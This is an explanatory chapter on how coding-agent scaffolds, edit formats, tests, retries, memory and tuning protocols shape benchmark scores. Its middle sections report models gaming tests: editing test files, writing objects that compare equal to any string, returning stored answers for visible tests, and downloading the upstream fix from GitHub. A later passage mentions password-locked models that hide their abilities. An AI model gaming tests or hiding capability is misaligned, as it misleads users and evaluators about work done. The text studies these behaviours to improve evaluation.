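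The patch format was the worst for nearly every model. Grok 4 failed to produce a usable patch 50.7% of the time, and GLM-4.7 failed 46.2%. Hashline equalled or beat search and replace for most models, and the weakest models gained the most. Grok Code Fast 1 rose from 6.7% to 68.3%. Gemini 3 Flash reached 78.3% with hashline, 5.0 points above its best result with another format. Grok 4 Fast wrote 61% fewer tokens because it no longer retried failed edits.

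There is little reason to expect gains of that size on SWE-bench. In Bölük's tasks, the description states what the bug is and roughly where it is, so most of the work is making the edit. When a model must first find the fault in a large repository, many attempts fail before the edit format matters. His grader also rejects correct fixes that differ from the original file, and he was testing his own invention. The 5.0-point gain for Gemini 3 Flash is nine tasks out of 180 and could be partly due to chance, but the gain for Grok Code Fast 1 is too large for chance to explain.

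Other work also finds that demanding formats lower weaker models' scores more. Bölük cites results from Aider, another open-source coding tool, in which a change of format raised GPT-4 Turbo's score from 26% to 59%, while GPT-3.5 scored only 19% with the same format because it could not reliably write valid diffs. According to *Diffs vs. Whole Files* (2026), Aider's tests across many models show that diff formats save tokens but produce more edits that the scaffold can't apply, especially with weaker models. *To Diff or Not to Diff?* (2026) found that diff formats based on line numbers scored far below whole-file rewriting on three coding models with about 7 to 14 billion parameters.

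The choice of tools may hardly matter for strong models. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) found that two of three recent open-weight models solved about as many tasks with a bare command line as with dedicated reading, searching and editing tools.

Some edits fail without an error message. If lines have shifted since the model last read the file, an edit that specifies line numbers will overwrite the wrong code. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) tested this by altering files between the reading and the edit. Formats that quote the code they change, or the code around it, never silently edited the wrong place. Formats that only name a location lack this protection, and replacing a whole function by name could go wrong even in an unaltered file if two functions shared that name. A count of rejected edits would not include these failures, though some would show up later as unexplained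 wrong answers.

Bölük concludes that the model often understands the task and is only "flaky at expressing itself". The Grok Code Fast 1 results clearly support this, since a model that can repair 68.3% of the files must understand far more than 6.7% of the bugs. *Copy-as-Decode* (2026) shows without using a model that the format alone can cause failures. A program was given the correct edits and wrote them in search-and-replace form, but 11 of 97 still failed because the quoted text occurred more than once in the file. Better coding ability would not have prevented these failures, although quoting a few more lines could have.

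Copying text exactly and following a documented notation are still useful skills, and a model that lacks them will cause trouble in other work too. One of Bölük's citations also suggests that the format is a smaller part of the problem than he implies. He mentions that only one model scored above 60% on *EDIT-Bench* (2025), a benchmark of realistic code edits. But the models in that benchmark rewrite all the code they receive, so their failures cannot come from a diff or search-and-replace format, and were mostly errors in the change itself.

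As with the linter, how to treat these failures depends on what is being measured. A product score should include them. An evaluator who wants the most a model can do should try several formats on development tasks and keep the best. A tester comparing models under common conditions can let each model use the edit format that its developer documents. In every case, publishing the share of edits that the scaffold rejected helps readers interpret the scores. If one model had 2% of its edits rejected and another had 50%, readers know that the gap in their scores is partly due to the edit format.

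### Running tests and writing them

Linters and edit tools deal with the form of the code. A test runs the program and compares its behavior with the expected behavior, so it can catch some wrong answers that a linter misses. Agents can use tests in different ways, with quite different effects on the score.

Usually the model changes the code, runs visible tests that the project's developers wrote, sees which ones fail and revises its change. The tests do part of the checking for the model, and they also show some of what the developers wanted the program to do. On SWE-bench the visible tests mostly check behaviour that already worked. They can show that a change has broken something, but usually not whether it has fixed the reported bug, because the test for that is hidden.

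If the scaffold lets the model see the grader's own tests, the pass rate measures how well the model can meet a known set of checks. A product might legitimately offer this to users who write their tests first, but comparing the result with ordinary SWE-bench scores would be misleading.

A model can also write its own tests. It might turn the bug report into a short script, confirm that the script fails, and work on the code until it passes. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) found little sign that this raises the pass rate, though many builders tell their agents to do it.

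The researchers first looked at how six models behaved in mini-SWE-agent on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, where the prompt suggests testing but leaves the details to the model. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote at least one test file on 83.6% of the tasks and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 wrote test files on 2.4% of the tasks and solved 71.8%. Kimi K2 Thinking wrote them on 97.6% and solved 63.4%. These models differ in many other ways, so the researchers changed the prompt for four of them, telling two to write at least one new test file and the other two to write none.

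| Model | Instruction | Solved before | Solved after | Change in input tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the changes in solved tasks is statistically significant. Token use changed much more. Kimi K2 Thinking needed about half the input tokens once it stopped writing tests. GPT-5.2's total stayed the same, but it solved 27 tasks that it had failed before and failed 27 that it had solved. With one run per task, nobody can tell how many of those changes came from the new instruction.

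Writing tests may still help. Both models that stopped writing tests solved slightly fewer tasks, and for Kimi K2 Thinking the data are compatible with a loss of up to 6.4 points. Chen and colleagues say they have not shown the two ways of working to be equally effective. The models also didn't always follow the instructions, and Gemini 3 Pro changed its behaviour on only 36.8% of the tasks. A model without test files could still run the project's own tests or try out a line of code directly. Some of the original runs also used slightly different versions of the scaffold or another route to the model. The results suggest that an instruction to write test files adds little for a strong model that can already run code.

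A likely reason is that a model's own test can only check the code against the model's understanding of the task. If the model has misread the bug report, the test will contain the same mistake, and the wrong code will pass. More than half of the checks in the test files required one exact value, which the model had to supply itself. In all five models with enough test files to study, lines that print a value outnumbered lines that test one. The models seem to have used these files largely to see what the program was doing, which they can also do without a test file.

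Correlations between testing and success are hard to interpret for a similar reason. In the data of Chen and colleagues, models ran their new tests more often on tasks they failed (6.45 times on average) than on tasks they solved (4.82 times), presumably because they kept trying when they were stuck. By contrast, Dan and colleagues report that runs with a test after the last edit had roughly double the odds of solving the task, but these may simply be the runs that reached their natural end. A builder can't infer from either figure what would happen if the scaffold forced every run to finish with a test.

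A scaffold can also use tests to choose among several finished answers. It has the model write several patches, runs the same tests on each, and submits the one that does best. This uses more compute as well as adding a tool, so it belongs with retries and other uses of repeated attempts.

### Passing the tests without doing the task

A model that can see its tests can write code to pass them instead of doing the task. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) measures how often this happens. It takes tasks from SWE-bench and from LiveCodeBench, a set of shorter programming problems, and changes the tests so that they contradict the task description. For example, if the task is to write a function that recognises prime numbers, the altered test might pass only if the function classifies 7 as not prime. A solution that follows the description fails that test, so every pass must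 come from a shortcut.

The researchers made two versions of each set. In the one-off version, they changed the expected result of a single check. In the conflicting version, they kept the original check and added a second one that contradicted it, so no normal program could satisfy both. A language model wrote the altered tests, and for the SWE-bench tasks the researchers threw out any that the developers' real fix or an empty patch could still pass. The agents could read and edit the test files, and could submit up to ten times with feedback on what had failed. The researchers told them to follow the description, leave the tests alone, and stop and explain if a test was wrong.

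GPT-5 passed 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. One Django test required the same value to equal two different strings, and GPT-5 passed it by writing a class whose objects compare as equal to any string.

Zhong and colleagues then varied parts of the scaffold, with these effects:

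- Hiding the tests brought the rate of shortcuts close to zero, but the models also solved fewer of the original, honest tasks.
- Making the tests readable but not editable restored the honest performance and stopped models from changing the tests. It did not stop them from writing code that recognises a particular test and returns the answer it wants.
- Allowing several submissions with feedback raised the average pass rate on the original SWE-bench tasks, with the tests visible, from 80% to 83%. It also raised the rate of shortcuts on the conflicting tasks from 33% to 38%.
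- Giving the agent a way to stop and ask for a human cut GPT-5's rate on the conflicting SWE-bench tasks from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. It helped much less with Claude Opus 4.1.
- The wording of the prompt mattered a great deal on the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks. With the two loosest prompts, GPT-5 and o3 took shortcuts more than 85% of the time. With the strictest prompt the rates were 1% and 33%, and the choice of prompt made no significant difference to scores on the original tasks.

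If adding a feedback loop raises a score by three points, some of that gain could come from shortcuts, because the third result shows that the loop also makes them more common. The gain and the increase in shortcuts were measured on different tasks, so one can't be subtracted from the other. The models tested are also from 2025. Impossible tasks put far more pressure on a model than ordinary ones, where an honest solution exists, so GPT-5's rate of 54% on them doesn't mean that 54% of its normal passes are false. But the researchers also read some suspicious runs on the original tasks and found that most were shortcuts, so the problem isn't confined to artificial cases.

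With ordinary tasks, a tester can look for the same behaviour by letting the model see one set of tests and grading it on another. The engineer who compared programming languages on the zstd decoder did this in a second experiment, where agents had to recreate Pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. He took the task from the benchmark ProgramBench, gave the agents the benchmark's materials and many tests, and scored their programs on other tests they never saw.

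He considered the hidden tests necessary because agents would detect a visible test's input and return the stored answer, sometimes even after he had told them not to cheat. Some agents instead built their programs around the structure of the visible tests but filled in each part with real code. These programs could handle many variations of the same test and little else, and a reviewer would have trouble distinguishing them from honest work. Hidden tests remove the need to make that judgment, because a program that handles only the familiar cases fails the new ones whatever the agent intended.

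Telling the agents not to cheat didn't stop the blatant cases, but they seemed to work differently once they knew that a hidden test set existed. Before he told them, several agents passed all the visible tests with programs too brittle to be useful. Afterwards, none of the agents at the highest effort setting scored 100% on the visible tests after its first turn, yet their scores on the hidden tests were substantially better. He gives no exact figures for this, so the size of the effect is unknown.

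The direction of the change still matters, because a tester who looked only at the visible tests would have concluded that the new sentence made the agents worse.

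## What workflows, retries and memory do to a score

Linters, edit tools and tests act on work the model has already decided to do. Workflows make some of the decisions for the model by fixing the order of the steps, and a scaffold's rules for retries and memory make others. As the scaffold makes more of these decisions, the score depends less on the model.

### Three levels of control

*The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* measures this with ComtradeBench, a set of data-collection tasks. The agent has to fetch every page of a table of trade records from a simulated web service, retry when the service fails, remove duplicates and summary rows, and submit the cleaned records. The agent always has the same three tools, which read the task, fetch a page and submit the result. The researchers varied how much of the remaining work the scaffold did:

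- At L0, the scaffold retries, turns the pages, removes the unwanted rows and submits. The model only fills blanks in a template, such as which query to run.
- At L1, the scaffold turns the pages and writes the final file. The model decides whether to retry or skip after a fault.
- At L2, the model does everything, including writing out the cleaned records.

The identical submissions from seven models, mentioned earlier, came from L0. A script with no language model at all scored 96.8 on the benchmark's published leaderboard, where Kimi and Claude both scored 97.5. When the researchers moved the same seven models to L2 on a task with many duplicate records, large differences appeared. Four of the seven are enough to show the pattern. The scores compare the submitted records with the true ones, and 1 is perfect:

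| Model | L0 | L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| GPT-4o | 1.000 | 0.400 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.000 | 0.000 |

A model can fail L2 through clumsiness. Llama fetched about 83% of the records at L1 but submitted nothing at L2, so its score of zero is weak evidence of how well it handles faults. The researchers also had to drop one task because it required the model to write out 750 rows, more than fits in a single submission. L1 was meant to isolate the decision about faults, but it did not distinguish between the models, since no model chose to skip in 120 attempts.

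The paper concludes from this that a score can support a claim about a model only if the model makes every decision the benchmark is meant to measure. A scaffold may turn pages, for example, if page-turning isn't being tested. If the scaffold makes a decision that is meant to be tested, the tester can either hand that decision back to the model or report the score as that of the model and scaffold together. The evidence comes from a small set of tasks in one artificial domain, but the rule seems sound for other benchmarks too.

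### Fixed workflows and short loops

Agentless, which researchers at the University of Illinois released in 2024, was the best-known fixed workflow for SWE-bench. It was also the best open scaffold in OpenAI's tests of GPT-4o, mentioned earlier. The model never chose its next action. The scaffold prompted it to narrow the search from files to functions to lines, then to write several candidate patches, and used tests and a vote to pick one. The short loop of mini-SWE-agent leaves all these steps to the model, so Agentless is closer to L0 and mini-SWE-agent is closer to L2. Neither scaffold could make all models score the same, because the model writes the repair in both.

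A fixed workflow made sense for the models of 2024 because it prevented them from stepping endlessly through search results, as GPT-4 Turbo had done. But it also gives the model little chance to recover if it picks the wrong file in an early step.

Recent models can apparently manage the loop themselves. In *What Does a Harness Buy?*, Liu and Han (2026) ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent and in two full products, Claude Code and OpenCode. They split SWE-bench Verified into its 45 hardest tasks and 447 others, and repeated many of the runs unchanged to measure how much scores vary by chance. On the larger set, which four of the models attempted, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points on average, with a 90% interval from −0.9 to +1.2. On the hard tasks, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of about 13% of tasks, about the same share as rerunning the same scaffold.

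Scores did differ for some pairings of scaffold and model. OpenCode trailed the other two scaffolds by 8 to 9 points with Qwen3.8-27B, apparently because it does not continue replies cut off by the output limit. But it beat mini-SWE-agent by 14 points on the hard tasks with DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash.

Agentless was not in this comparison, so the results don't prove that fixed workflows are now worse, but they suggest that a strong model needs little direction to fix a bug. The short loop has become a common point of comparison. For example, *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) uses mini-SWE-agent as its compact control. The most lasting part of Agentless is probably its practice of writing several patches and choosing among them.

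A single added step can still matter if it prevents a common mistake. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents on SWE-bench that committed their changes to the project's history before submitting, so they submitted an empty patch and failed however good the repair was. Checking the pending changes before submission raised the pass rate by over 2%. This step reflects knowledge of how SWE-bench collects answers and adds no programming skill.

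Outside programming, the best workflow also depends on the model. *The Harness Is the Model* (2026) tested four models on cases about banks' conduct rules, using a fixed pipeline, a tool loop and three variations. Averaged over the models, the share of correct cases varied only from 87.3% to 92.1% between workflows. But Qwen3.8-flash-next was the most compliant of the four models when a reviewer checked the answers (93.6%) and the least compliant when it had to search for the policy (82.1%). The exact ranks are unreliable because the margins of error of neighbouring models overlap.

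### Retries

If an agent has a chance p of solving a task on each independent attempt, the earlier example of pass@3 generalises to

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

It is tempting to put a published pass rate into this formula, but p differs from task to task. Consider two agents that both score 40% on a single attempt:

| | One attempt | At least one success in five | Five successes in five |
|---|---|---|---|
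| Agent A: p = 0.4 on every task | 40% | 92% | 1% |
| Agent B: p = 0.8 on half the tasks, 0 on the rest | 40% | 50% | 16% |

Agent B gains little from more attempts, because no number of retries helps on tasks where p is 0. Since the formula gives diminishing returns as p rises, using the average p always overstates the result when p differs between tasks. The correct method is to calculate pass@k for each task and then average the results.

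Real agents seem to resemble Agent B more than Agent A. *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* (Ben Sghaier, Li et al., 2026) ran one model twice on each of 50 SWE-bench Verified tasks, in each of 35 releases of the same coding tool. The average pass rate was 30.5%, and the two attempts had the same outcome 87.7% of the time. If every task had had a 30.5% chance of being solved, the attempts would have agreed only about 58% of the time. The model solved about 37% of tasks at least once in two attempts (the average pass rate plus half the disagreement rate), while the formula with p = 0.305 gives 52%. GPT-5's repeated attempts in the previous section fit this pattern, since the 19 tasks it never solved limit its pass@5 to 62%.

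The last column of the table gives pass^k, the chance that all k attempts succeed. Agent B scores far higher than Agent A on this measure but lower on pass@5. A safety evaluator may care most about pass@k, since an attacker can try repeatedly and may need only one success. A company that wants to leave an agent unsupervised should look at pass^k. The *APEX-Accounting* (2026) leaderboard reports pass@1, pass@8 and pass^8, so readers can use the measure that fits their purpose.

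Even a high pass@k may be of little use to somebody who needs a single answer. The hidden tests reveal which of the five patches is right, but a user with an unfixed bug doesn't have them, so something else has to choose. If s is the chance that this selector picks a correct patch when at least one exists, then

score = s · pass@k

Picking one of the attempts at random brings the score back to that of a single attempt. For Agent A, that is 40%, although its pass@5 is 92%. A selector that is right 70% of the time would reach about 65%. For Agent B, even a perfect selector could add only ten points. A scaffold that retries until the grader accepts an answer is in effect using the hidden tests as a perfect selector, so its score amounts to pass@k.

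When Anthropic announced Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, it published scores with and without a custom scaffold. With a simple scaffold and one attempt per task, the model scored 63.7% on the 489 SWE-bench Verified tasks that worked on Anthropic's machines. The better-known figure of 62.3% counts the other 11 tasks as failures. The custom scaffold had the model write several patches in parallel, discarded those that broke visible tests, and used a scoring model to rank the rest. This raised the score on the same 489 tasks to 70.3%. The extra 6.6 points come partly from the additional computation and the scoring model, so comparing 70.3% with a rival's single-attempt score would overrate Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

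Counting the tasks that at least one of several scaffolds solves raises the same difficulty. The total is always at least as high as the best scaffold's score, but some of the difference comes from extra attempts rather than from different strengths. In the tests by Liu and Han, the tasks that only one scaffold solved in one run were not the tasks that only it solved in the next. A tester should compare the total with the number of tasks one scaffold solves in as many attempts before crediting the scaffolds with different abilities.

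### Memory

A scaffold's memory rule matters most when the conversation approaches the model's input limit, called its context window. Lewis (2026), in *Same Model, Different Harness*, compared two settings of one scaffold. The plain setting kept the whole conversation and stopped the run when the window was full, even if the patch was unfinished. The other began shortening old tool results once the prompt filled half the window. It left the four newest results whole and cut older ones to their beginning and end, halving the permitted length each time a result's age doubled.

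This second setting was a package that contained more than the memory rule. It also reminded the model to change its approach when it repeated a failing command, and it corrected a few predictable mistakes in commands. Lewis ran both settings with the open model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on 169 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, using context windows of three sizes:

| Context window | Solved with the plain setting | Solved with the package |
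|---|---|---|
| 20,480 tokens | 43 | 72 |
| 43,008 tokens | 76 | 87 |
| 262,144 tokens | 102 | 101 |

The package helped a great deal when the context window was small and made no visible difference when it was large. With the smallest window, runs with the package took about twice as many turns as runs in the plain setting, partly because some continued that would otherwise have stopped. The study doesn't separate the effect of shorter tool results from that of the reminders, and it ran each task only once per setting.

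Lewis then used the same package, without retuning it, on three other models with the smallest window. Devstral rose from 22 solved tasks to 53, Qwen3.8 from 32 to 54, and Nemotron from 16 to 25. Qwen3.8's lead over Devstral shrank from ten tasks in the plain setting to one with the package, so a tester comparing the two models would have had to decide which gap to report.

The gains on three new models are good evidence that the package isn't fitted to one model. They are weaker evidence that it isn't fitted to the benchmark, because Lewis chose the settings during development that included runs on tasks from the same benchmark families.

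Testers can check whether memory matters for their own scores by counting the runs that reach the context limit. With Lewis's largest window, fewer than 1% of tasks did. This helps explain how mini-SWE-agent, which has no memory management and stops when the window is full, can score about as well as products that automatically summarise old messages. Memory probably matters more in longer jobs, and in ARC-AGI-3's games it matters whether the scaffold keeps the model's earlier reasoning.

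### New releases of the same tool

*Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) counted 1,911 releases of five coding agents up to late August 2026, so product scores can go out of date quickly. Ben Sghaier and colleagues tested whether such tools improve over time, using 35 releases of Qwen Code, Alibaba's command-line coding tool. They kept the model fixed on their own server and changed only the release.

The pass rate varied between 23% and 39% across releases with no significant upward trend, and an early release had the highest score. Meanwhile, average token use per task rose from about 391,000 in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. The opening prompt had grown by 8% and the runs took 18% more turns. Both changes greatly increase token use because the scaffold resends the whole conversation to the model at every turn.

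Version 0.1.5 of the scaffold came out a day after version 0.1.4 and had the same 26% pass rate, but used 52% more tokens. The developers had rewritten the search tools and changed how the scaffold presents tool results to the model. Both changes passed the project's automatic checks, which tested whether the software ran correctly but didn't measure how much work the agent needed.

The differences in pass rate between releases are harder to interpret. The two runs of each release disagreed on about 12% of tasks. A rough calculation suggests that, with this much disagreement, 35 equally good releases would spread over about ten points by chance, compared with the 16 points observed. Some releases may have been better than others, but 50 tasks run twice can't reliably identify them. Ben Sghaier and colleagues argue that the two runs agreed closely enough to rule out chance, which seems too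 strong. They also stopped each attempt after 600 seconds, which might have hidden gains in newer releases that worked longer.

A product score therefore needs an exact version number. The rise in token use also means that a newer release could reach a fixed token limit sooner and score lower, even if it would solve just as many tasks without the limit.

### Scaffolds that hold the solution

A scaffold can contain so much of the method for solving a task that the model has little left to do. In *AI4AI at Test-Time*, Qian, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had various language models write scaffolds for a weaker one, GPT-5.4-mini. The tasks came from four benchmarks of theory of mind, the ability to work out what other people believe and want. Each model writing a scaffold received 195 questions with answers, could write any program around the weaker model, and could test it on those questions. The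 researchers then ran each finished scaffold on 3,900 questions.

GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.488 without a scaffold, 0.763 on average over 57 scaffolded runs, and 0.912 in the best run. The larger GPT-5.4 scored only 0.619 without a scaffold. The test set seems to include the 195 questions the builders had seen, but these are too few to explain the gains.

How much of the work moved into code varied by benchmark. The table gives the average scores with scaffolds written by GPT-5.5, the best builder, and the approximate share of questions that code or fixed rules answered, averaged over the runs that recorded it:

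| Benchmark | GPT-5.4-mini alone | With GPT-5.5's scaffolds | Answered by code or rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigToM | 0.503 | 1.000 | 94% |
| Hi-ToM | 0.569 | 0.803 | 51% |
| MMToM-QA | 0.412 | 0.842 | 44% |
| MuMA-ToM | 0.469 | 0.857 | 36% |

BigToM has the clearest shortcut. The answers to its questions depend on whether a character noticed a change, for example whether the owner of a jar saw somebody replace its contents. The wording often reveals this, so a program can match the wording and pick the answer by rule. Qian and colleagues found that scaffolds tended to score higher the more questions they answered this way. In one run, code or rules answered practically every question on all four benchmarks and scored 0.879, with almost no use of GPT-5.4-mini.

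These programs worked on thousands of questions that the builders had not seen, so they did not just store answers. On average, the best score on the 195 questions was only 0.021 higher than the final score. The programs' rules captured the structure of these four benchmarks, and the study doesn't test whether those rules would work on stories written in a different way.

Like L0, such scaffolds can erase the difference between models. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 0.761 without a scaffold, 27 points above GPT-5.4-mini. With a scaffold that people designed for these tasks, the two models scored 0.941 and 0.939. The scaffolds written by language models helped Gemini much less than GPT-5.4-mini, and nearly all of Gemini's gain came from BigToM. Every builder also lowered Gemini's score on at least one benchmark, which suggests that detailed instructions can hinder a model that can already do the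 task.

Internet access can have a similar effect without any special code. In Liu and Han's early runs, the agents could use the web, and DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the developers' own fix from GitHub in 71% of their attempts. Liu and Han discarded those runs and cut off network access.

### What a loop can compute

There is also a mathematical reason why a scaffold can do more than the model inside it. In *Understanding the Benefits of Scaffolds through Computational Separations*, Gai, Block and Risteski (2026) consider the task of deciding whether you can drive from junction s to junction t on a map of one-way streets with N junctions.

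In their construction, the model only has to look up in a table whether a street leads directly from one given junction to another. The scaffold keeps a list of the junctions it has reached, starting with s. It queries the model about the streets leading out of each one and adds any new junctions to the list. Once it finds no new junctions, t is reachable only if it is on the list. This takes at most N² queries and memory proportional to N.

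The theorem says that a certain kind of model can't solve the whole problem by itself on every map. It rests on several assumptions:

- The model is a transformer, the usual design for language models, with a fixed number of layers. Its size grows no faster than a polynomial in the length of the input, and its arithmetic has limited precision.
- If it writes out intermediate steps, their number grows only with the logarithm of the length of the input.
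- NL is not contained in TC⁰. TC⁰ is, roughly, the class of problems that circuits with a fixed number of layers can solve, and it includes everything this kind of model can compute. NL is a class of problems solvable with very little memory, and the street-map problem is among its hardest. Most experts believe this assumption, but nobody has proved it.

Under these assumptions, if the model could solve every map, the street-map problem would be in TC⁰. A very simple circuit can translate any other problem in NL into a street-map problem, so all of NL would be in TC⁰, which contradicts the last assumption.

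The theorem covers only short chains of reasoning, and many current models write long ones, so they may not always need a scaffold for such problems. The theorem also concerns all possible maps, however large, while a benchmark contains a limited number of tasks. In Gai and colleagues' experiments, the scaffold's advantage depended on the size of the model and the length of its reasoning. On competition mathematics, a scaffold that called the small model Qwen3-1.7B 85 times reached 43.6%. Copies of the same model, trained to reproduce the scaffold's work in one reply, levelled off near 36%, but a model with 4 billion parameters closed the gap. In an arithmetic task that takes 20 steps, a model that had learned to write at least 19 of them did as well as the scaffold.

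The theorem is still useful for interpreting scores, because it separates the search from the lookups. Any model that can read the table correctly would score 100% on the map problems in this scaffold, and so would a few lines of ordinary code. Replacing the model with ordinary code is also a simple way to check other scaffolds, and the script without a language model served this purpose for ComtradeBench. If a trivial program scores nearly as well as the models, the benchmark mostly measures the scaffold.

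## Tuning a scaffold without fitting it to the test tasks

A scaffold that nobody has debugged will often make a model look worse than it is, so most builders have to do some tuning. To find out whether the tuning also helps on new tasks, a builder needs a fixed order of work:

1. Split the tasks into development tasks and held-out tasks before looking at any of them.
2. Improve the scaffold on the development tasks only.
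3. Freeze everything that can change the score, including the prompts, tools, retry and memory rules, budget and model version.
4. Run the held-out tasks once, with both the frozen scaffold and the one he started from.
5. Publish the held-out scores and a record of every variant he tried.

"Once" here means one look at the results. The builder may run each held-out task several times and average the results, provided he chose the number of runs beforehand.

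Splitting first matters because a builder can't forget the failures he has studied. If he has already studied failures from all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a random split of those tasks won't leave him any unseen ones for testing, and he has to find new tasks. The split also has to suit the claim. A random split of SWE-bench Verified puts Django tasks on both sides, so a prompt with advice about Django would raise both scores. To support a claim about unfamiliar projects, a builder should keep all of each project's tasks on the same side.

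Whoever tunes a scaffold also has to decide how many tasks to hold out. *HarnessCompass* (2026) describes a system tuned on 50 random tasks from SWE-bench Verified and reports its score on the other 450 separately. *DarwinX* (2026) used 94 command-line tasks for tuning, froze the scaffold, and allowed one attempt at each of 41 others. The agent solved 28, or 68.3%. The procedure was sound, but with so few tasks the margin of error is about 14 points either way. With 450 tasks it would be between four and five points.

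When tasks are scarce, it is usually better to keep more of them for the final score. Stanford AIMS Lab's *compass and certificate* recalls an old distinction between formative evaluation, which helps improve something during development, and summative evaluation, which judges the finished product. Development scores are formative. They can still show the builder which changes help even if they are all several points too high, but the held-out score itself has to be accurate.

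Some builders set aside a third group of tasks, often called validation tasks, to choose among the finished candidates, so that they don't automatically pick the one that fits the development tasks most closely. *Harness-Delta Attribution* (2026) found that this helped in some settings but did not reliably prevent overfitting.

Publishing the full record is probably the easiest step for builders to skip, because failed variants look like wasted effort. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, proposes a protocol for registering an evaluation in advance and reporting it afterwards. A dated plan makes it harder for builders to dismiss a disappointing final run as a practice run.

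### Which failures may be repaired, and when

During the final run, the model service may also go down, or a task may need a file that no longer exists. It would be wrong to count these as failures of the model, but a builder who repairs whatever he likes is using the held-out tasks as development tasks.

METR's guidelines for elicitation address this problem. They accompany an example protocol, which METR (2024) wrote for testing whether AI systems pose risks by acting autonomously. Evaluators sort the failures they see into three kinds:

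| Kind of failure | Example | During development | In the final run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | The agent submits without checking its answer, though it has plenty of tokens left | Fix all of them | Fix them too |
| Real | The model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical concept | Try in good faith to fix them | Leave them as failures |
| Trade-off | The agent checks every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens | Fix at least the most important ones, or decide to treat them as spurious | Leave them, unless the evaluator chose to treat them as spurious |

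A spurious failure has little to do with the model's ability, and a small fix for it should work on almost any set of tasks. In the first example, the scaffold could show the model how many tokens remain and remind it to check its work. Other spurious failures include refusing on ethical grounds, asking a human for clarification when no human is there, and doing half the job and then suggesting that someone else finish it. Software bugs usually count as spurious failures too.

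A real failure has no obvious fix, because nobody knows in advance whether better tools or further training would help. When the problem is a trade-off, there is an obvious fix for the task at hand, but it may make the agent worse at other tasks. Telling the overcareful agent to hurry would fix that run, but it could cause careless mistakes on a task where checking matters.

Some agents on SWE-bench, for example, submitted empty patches because they had already committed their changes to the project's history. METR counts ignorance of how the scaffold works as spurious, so an evaluator could explain the submission rule to the model even during the final run. But METR treats a missing fact as spurious only if the fact is useful in general, which excludes knowing how to run Django's tests. An evaluator can include a hint about Django only if it comes from the development tasks.

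An apparent software bug can also count as a weakness of the agent. If a browsing tool fails to display part of one website, and the fix is extra code for that website, METR wants evaluators to treat the failure as the agent's, because such fixes make overfitting more likely.

Evaluators repeat the cycle of running, sorting and fixing on the development tasks until no spurious failures remain and they have dealt with every major type of failure, or at least the five most important types if new ones keep appearing. The guidelines are not fully consistent about how to treat real failures in the final run. Under the main rule, evaluators leave them alone, but under the step-by-step version they may patch over a failure if they chose to do so during development. The main rule is safer if the held-out score is meant to show what the agent can do without help.

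METR permits repairs in the final run because it wants to know the most a model can do, and a crash is not evidence of that. An evaluator may fix the fault and rerun the task, continue the run from the point of failure, or count the run as a success. METR's *autonomy evals guide* says the result will be too high if evaluators wrongly label failures as spurious, and too low if they miss failures that are spurious. METR hopes a small experienced team could do the whole process within a month.

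Rerunning failed tasks after a bug fix can raise a score even when the fix does nothing. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving each of 100 tasks, and it solves 50. The evaluator blames ten of the failures on a harmless bug, fixes it and reruns those ten. About five will succeed, which raises the score to about 55%. Rerunning every task on which the bug occurred, including those the agent solved, avoids this bias.

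METR's safeguards mostly protect against scores that are too low. Under its guidelines, an evaluator's choices about reruns should never reduce the total score, and a marked drop is a sign of gaming. An outside reviewer reads the failed runs and checks that each failure has an explanation and a permitted reason to count. This makes sense for a safety test, where a developer might want its model to look harmless. A company advertising a coding agent has the opposite motive, so a reviewer of its score should read the runs that became successes after a repair.

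Another warning sign is a development score far above the held-out score, especially if the agent seems to fail in different ways on the two sets. In that case, METR recommends also testing a version of the agent that is less closely fitted to the development tasks, to see whether the tuning has made the agent worse on new ones. METR also suggests trying the whole procedure on a "password-locked" model, trained to hide its abilities unless it receives a password. If the elicitation works, the locked model should score about as well as the unlocked one.

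In a podcast interview, AXRP's *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Beth Barnes of METR described this approach as closer to a protocol than to an ordinary benchmark, which is usually just a dataset. METR had not tested its guidelines when it published them, but evaluators still refer to the protocol. A best-practice guide from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, lists it as one of the sources to consult on scaffold design.

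### The UK institute's protocol

In July 2025, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. It describes a checklist that AISI researchers use when testing for cyber, autonomous and criminal abilities. AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved results as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would have.

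AISI treats each attempt to improve a scaffold as an experiment. Researchers establish a baseline, choose the type of analysis and run a pilot study. They check whether the development and test sets contain different kinds of task, and whether information has leaked from one set to the other. They report the results in a common format, including changes that did not help, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

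Both documents' main advice is to work hard on the scaffold while protecting the test tasks. METR has rules for each kind of failure and for when it appears. AISI tells its researchers to find and fix "egregious failures", but doesn't explain in its post how these differ from ordinary ones. However, METR doesn't ask evaluators in its guidelines to run a pilot study or record unsuccessful changes. A pilot on a few development tasks would reveal many of the crashes and wrong time limits that METR's evaluators otherwise have to fix in the final run.

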